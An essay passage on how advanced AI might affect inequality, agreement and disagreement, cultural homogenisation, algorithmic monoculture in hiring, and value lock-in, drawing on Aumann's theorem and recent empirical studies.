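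Technology could soften this. Builders might create new coastlines, and some people might be satisfied with a perfect simulated view. Status is easier to create than land, because people can start new contests. A country with thousands of choirs, chess clubs and cycling leagues has thousands of people near the top of something, and someone who comes last in one can join another. But only a few people can lead a contest that everybody cares about.

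People disagree about how much inequality matters once everyone has enough to live on. Thompson asks why anyone should mind not owning the robots if their every material desire is met. The blogger thezvi writes in *Dos Capital* that he would happily accept a thousand times his present wealth and no ageing, even if other people owned galaxies. He also cites a recent meta-analysis in *Nature* that found economic inequality is not associated with poorer well-being or mental health.

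Many people don't share his attitude. In *Is More Always Better?* (1998), Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked people at Harvard whether they would prefer to earn $50,000 when others earned $25,000, or $100,000 when others earned $200,000, with prices the same in both cases. About half chose the smaller income. Far fewer made the equivalent choice about holidays, so people seem to compare themselves with others much more in some areas of life than in different ones.

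Low status may also harm people who have enough to live on. Michael Marmot and colleagues followed British civil servants from 1967 and found that men in the lowest grade were about three times as likely as those in the highest to die within ten years. Few of the men were destitute, and smoking and other known risks explained only part of the difference. Nobody has fully separated the effect of rank from that of childhood, stress at work, or illness that held some men's careers back. If the harm came mainly from having a boss and little control over the working day, the end of most jobs might remove it, but material abundance would not remove harm that came from being at the bottom of a hierarchy people cared about.

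Political influence is the positional good that matters most, because a country passes only one budget and people cannot start another parliament as they can start another choir. If everyone's income tripled, rival donors could spend three times as much on campaigns, but there would be no more seats to win. Thezvi, who sees nothing wrong with unequal wealth in itself, accepts that people are often right to fear it because it turns into power. A family with a comfortable allowance has reason to mind how much richer others are if richer people can use their money to get the allowance cut. Strict limits on political donations and media ownership might protect the allowance while slowing growth less than equalising wealth would, but enforcing them would require a government that still answered to its citizens.

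## Whether differences of value and culture would persist

Even citizens with equal wealth and influence could want different things. One might want shops to close on Sundays, while her neighbour wants them open all night. If both trusted the same superintelligent adviser, they might come to agree, or they might use its help to live even more differently. Agreement would be more likely if their dispute were about facts rather than values, because an adviser can settle factual questions more easily.

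### Agreement about facts

A theorem in *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) implies that rational people should not go on disagreeing about facts. It states that if two people have the same prior beliefs, and their current opinions about an event are common knowledge between them, those opinions must be the same. A prior belief is the probability someone gives to an event before seeing any evidence. An opinion is common knowledge if both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that, and so on.

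One of Aumann's examples is a coin that may be biased. Ann and Ben both start out thinking every degree of bias is equally likely, and each tosses the coin once in private. Ann gets heads, so she puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3. Ben gets tails and puts it at 1/3. When they tell each other these figures, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. This is harder if neither knows how many times the other tossed the coin. Ben would also have said 1/3 after one head in four tosses, but the right answer given all their evidence would then have been 3/7. Aumann's theorem implies that if they keep exchanging revised figures, they will end up with the same one.

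Two people who know each other's opinions may still disagree until they announce them. Suppose a dealer draws one of four cards, A, B, C or D, and A and D win a prize. He tells Ann whether the card is in the first pair or the second, and tells Ben only whether it is D. The card is A, so Ann puts the chance of a prize at 1/2 and Ben puts it at 1/3. Each can work out the other's figure, but they still disagree, because Ben can't be sure that Ann knows his. When Ben says "1/3", Ann learns that he knows the card isn't D. She still says "1/2", so Ben can rule out C, because she would have said "0" if the card were in the second pair. He then moves to 1/2 too.

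People who simply adopted a trusted adviser's forecast would agree with each other without any of this reasoning. But most people would probably combine the forecast with what they had seen for themselves, and their agreement could then depend on whether they heard the forecast together or in separate private chats.

The theorem's conditions rarely hold. Aumann noted that people who respect each other's intelligence may still suspect each other of systematic bias. Lederman's *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* identifies four further assumptions that the theorem's proof needs but its usual statement omits, including that it is common knowledge which prior the two people share. The paper gives examples in which people share a prior, have common knowledge of each other's opinions, and still disagree because one of the four assumptions fails.

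Most groups don't come close to meeting these conditions, even when they have good reason to pool what they know. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three job candidates. Each member's information pointed to a different candidate, and members earned a bonus only if all three chose the right one. Only 32.6% of groups managed this unaided, compared with 56.5% with help from a language model that summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued against hasty agreement. The model wasn't told which candidate was best.

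A superintelligent adviser that knew all the facts would presumably do even better. But the researchers had told participants that the best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings, whereas real hiring committees often disagree about what makes a candidate best.

### Why the theorem does not cover values

Aumann's theorem is about the probability of an event, such as a flood. The two ministers who disagreed about the flood barrier had already accepted the same forecast. If one of them learns that her colleague cares more about a medieval church than she does, she has no reason to care more about it herself, unless she thinks there is a correct answer and he is the better judge of it. Even if there are moral facts to discover, the theorem would apply only to people who started with the same moral beliefs, and people brought up in different cultures often start with different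 ones.

*Agreeing to disagree politically* accepts that people who agree on the facts can still differ in their values, but questions whether liberals can reasonably disagree about policy. It argues that a good liberal should not give her values extra weight in public debate just because they are hers, much as a rational person should not favour evidence just because she found it herself. But someone who opposes abortion usually does so because she thinks it is wrong, not because the conviction is her own.

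### Similar answers from different systems

An adviser could make people more alike without changing anyone's values, by giving everyone the same ideas. This would be a form of homogenisation, the narrowing of differences in opinions, choices or expression when many people use the same systems. Competition between AI companies might not prevent it. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 language models 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each, and scored how similar the answers were in meaning, up to a maximum of 1. For 79% of the requests, a model's own answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as close, averaging 0.71 to 0.82. Asked for a motto for a self-help page, two models from the same Chinese company gave exactly the same one: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

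Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these scores need a better comparison. Jiang and colleagues compared them with the scores for answers to unrelated requests, which are about 0.11. Almost any two sensible answers to the same request would look alike by that standard. Schaeffer and colleagues paired answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request. Those pairs typically scored about 0.7, and 20% to 32% exceeded 0.8. The original pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so the models seem to repeat themselves, but less than the raw scores suggest.

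Nobody knows whether people would give more varied answers. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river, but people have made that comparison since antiquity. The researchers tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, then left them out because they suspected AI had written most of them. They found that rewording the request made the models' answers more varied by most measures, though it didn't clearly increase the number of distinct ideas.

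### Writing and deliberating with AI

Similar answers matter most if people adopt them. For the main experiment in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs about political proposals and then edited AI-written versions of their opinions. Readers who didn't know which paragraphs were AI-assisted rated those paragraphs as more alike on 22 of 29 attributes. This was partly because AI changed the weakest writing most. Writers who had seemed unsure of themselves gained 18 points on a 100-point scale of confidence, while those who already seemed confident gained fewer than three. Writers preferred the AI version to their own in 63% of cases.

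AI also made these writers' opinions look more extreme. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, found nearly the opposite when they asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness. Heavy use of AI was associated with almost 70% more essays that took neither side. The results may differ because Röttger and colleagues gave the AI each writer's position, while Abdulhai and colleagues let people use it however they liked. Only 27 people in the second study chose to use AI heavily, and people without a firm opinion may have been more likely to do so.

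AI can also erode cultural differences in writing. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) reports an experiment with 118 Indians and Americans in which AI suggestions pushed the Indians' writing toward Western styles. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) cites an earlier experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which ideas from AI made individual stories better but more similar to one another. Each writer then has a good reason to accept the help, even if readers end up with less variety.

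AI has sometimes made group discussions more varied. Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025), in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, tested a bot that raised arguments nobody in a chatroom had mentioned. In the first of two experiments, groups with the bot made an average of 16.2 distinct arguments, compared with 14.7 without it. But in the second, most versions of the bot made people feel that the discussion was less representative. *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026) found that people's posts were less alike when AI agents took part, with an average similarity of about 0.30, compared with 0.40 without them, though the experiment had only nine discussion threads.

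Opinions can also converge without AI. In *Beyond Polarization* (2026), the spread of opinion shrank by more than 10% on 20 of 44 questions among people who took part in structured discussions, but on only six in the control group. Some convergence is a normal result of listening to other people, so a study of AI-assisted deliberation should compare its results with the convergence that occurs in discussions without AI.

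AI may also change where people form their opinions. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026), some participants spent seven minutes talking with a neutral chatbot about the reasons for their opinions before a group discussion. Their discussions were better argued and more respectful, but they changed their opinions after talking to the chatbot, whereas other participants did so after talking to the group. If millions of people prepared for debates with the same system, a slight slant in its questions could influence all of them before they met.

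The narrowing could be greater if AI systems debated on people's behalf. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) reports that groups of language models started with about a third of the diversity of views found in human groups. A parliament of AI delegates would therefore need to make sure each delegate represented its citizen's views.

### One system in place of many

Similar systems can harm people more directly when they make decisions about them. Suppose a good candidate applies to ten employers, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting her. If their mistakes are independent, all ten reject her about once in ten million cases (0.2¹⁰). If they all use one system that makes mistakes just as often, all ten reject her in one case in five. She gets two wrongful rejections on average in both cases, but with the shared system she gets either ten or none.

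Researchers call this reliance on a single system algorithmic monoculture. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed that it can lower the overall quality of decisions even if the shared algorithm is more accurate for each employer on its own.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that monoculture makes the same people more likely to be shut out everywhere. The figure of one in ten million exaggerates how well applicants are protected today, because human employers often share prejudices. If one good candidate in ten has a career gap, and all ten employers reject anyone with such a gap, a shared system that wrongly rejected one good candidate in twenty would shut out fewer good candidates overall.

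*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) similarly concludes that in one model of a hiring market, monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. But overall welfare can stay high even if the same few people are rejected every time, because someone else gets the job. When employers use different systems, a candidate rejected by one for an eccentric reason can try another. If they all use the same system, she needs another way to get a second opinion, such as an appeal to a different system.

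### Systems for different values

A single system could give different people different advice. For example, it could recommend an ordinary mortgage to one family and an interest-free arrangement to another whose religion forbids interest. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) describes research on "pluralistic alignment", which tries to make AI accommodate conflicting values, and notes that developers can already train models on the values of a particular population.

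Countries and religious groups can also build their own systems. In 2025 Swiss public institutions released Apertus, a language model whose training data include Swiss German and Romansh, which has only tens of thousands of speakers. Magisterium AI answers questions about Catholic teaching from church documents. A community that can't afford to train its own model could adapt one from a large company, though the adapted model might keep some of that company's assumptions about what a normal family or a sensible career looks like.

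Cheaper services could especially help small communities. Suppose a school textbook in a minority language costs €40,000 to produce and 400 pupils need it, so each copy costs €100. If AI cut the total to €400, each copy would cost €1. The community could also have legal advice, films and medical information in its own language, and fewer young people would need to switch languages to succeed.

People may also be able to mix without becoming alike. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025), participants could get AI help with their messages and move between discussion groups. They changed their position in only 6.4% of cases. Groups that exchanged more positively framed messages tended to become more mixed, mainly because of who joined and left.

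But the same tools could make it easier to leave a community. A teenager in a strict religious village could privately ask an AI adviser how people live elsewhere, and learn far more than her grandmother ever did. If her parents chose an adviser that followed the village's values, it might refuse to answer. When the community's values conflict with hers, the system cannot follow both, so someone has to decide which it follows.

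### When personalisation entrenches views

Personalised advice could also confirm what people already think. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), people talked with chatbots that presented themselves as political allies or opponents. Conversations that defied people's expectations reduced polarisation, but people were most satisfied when an ally agreed with them. A company competing for users would therefore have a reason to offer them a chatbot ally that agrees with them.

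This shows only that people like agreement. *Generative Echo Chamber?* (2024), by Nikhil Sharma, Vera Liao and Ziang Xiao, gives more direct evidence of entrenchment. People who looked into controversial topics with an AI search assistant asked more one-sided questions than people using ordinary web search, especially if the assistant shared their opinion. Earlier experiments on flattery found that agreeable advice made people more certain they were right in a quarrel. These experiments were short, so they don't show how years with a personal adviser would affect people. Chatbots can also weaken fixed opinions. Li and colleagues cite research in which talking to one durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories.

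An adviser can serve someone's values without confirming their beliefs about the facts. For example, it could help a pacifist campaign for disarmament but warn her that the treaty she supports will probably fail. Choosing which facts to mention is harder. If her adviser told her mostly about the victims of wars, and her neighbour's adviser told him mostly about countries that were invaded after they disarmed, neither person would believe anything false. They could still come to disagree more, and they would need to talk to each other to find out why.

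### Opinions, ways of life and institutions

People could become more alike in their opinions but not in their ways of life, or the other way round. Two villages might trust the same adviser's estimate of how harmful alcohol is, yet one might ban alcohol while the other opens a brewery. Institutions, such as courts and licensing laws, could also differ or be identical regardless of how people live.

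Most of the experiments measured what people wrote or said in a single session. They are therefore fairly good evidence about how people express their opinions, weaker evidence about the opinions they hold, and very weak evidence about how they live. The study of Indian and American writers comes closest to measuring how people live, but people who write about a festival in a more Western style may still celebrate it. The research on algorithmic monoculture concerns institutions, specifically what happens when many organisations make decisions in the same way.

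History suggests that ways of life can survive great pressure. The Amish, a Christian group in North America that limits its use of modern technology, have grown from several thousand people in 1900 to about 400,000, although their neighbours drive cars and watch television. But they have needed help from institutions. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade, despite a state law requiring children to stay longer. If a single system interpreted every law the same way, without exceptions, such communities might disappear even though the system respected everybody's private opinions.

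### Value lock-in

Many liberals want a society with varied private lives and common basic rules. *The Impossibility of a Bayesian Liberal?* describes how liberals since John Locke have set aside disagreements about the good life to agree on fair terms for living together. Such terms become more worrying if nobody can change them later. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill calls it "value lock-in" when one set of values remains dominant in the world for an extremely long time.

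Private diversity can make lock-in harder to notice. In the early United States, there were many churches and white Americans could worship as they liked, with a constitutional guarantee of religious freedom from 1791. But the constitution also prevented Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808, and prohibited any amendment to that clause until then. Enslaved people had no say in these restrictions.

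Superintelligent systems could make rules permanent in a similar way. Imagine a country with fifty religious and cultural communities, each with a faithful AI adviser and its own schools and holidays. One national system drafts the laws and assesses every proposed constitutional amendment, and its designers told it to block any that might cause instability. Daily life could be more varied than ever, but a later generation that wanted to give animals legal rights or abolish inheritance might never be able to.

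Lock-in could also happen without anyone blocking an amendment. Abdulhai and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI models can reinforce their own earlier outputs. Suppose 70% of the texts used to train a system support keeping the voting age at 18, and the system takes that side in 90% of its answers. If those answers make up half of the next system's training texts, and the other half are like the original texts, 80% of the new texts will support keeping it at 18. Even though no person had changed their mind, the new system could treat the question as more settled than the old one did.

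Most people would want some rules to be very hard to change, such as a ban on slavery. Germany's Basic Law forbids amendments that would abolish its protection of human dignity or its democratic system, because its drafters had seen the Nazis destroy a democracy partly by legal means. But the Basic Law will lapse if the German people freely adopt a new constitution. A country that relied on a superintelligent system to enforce its basic rules could include a similar provision, but it would need to decide who judged whether the people had chosen freely. If the system itself made that judgement, people could change every rule except its designers' idea of a free choice.
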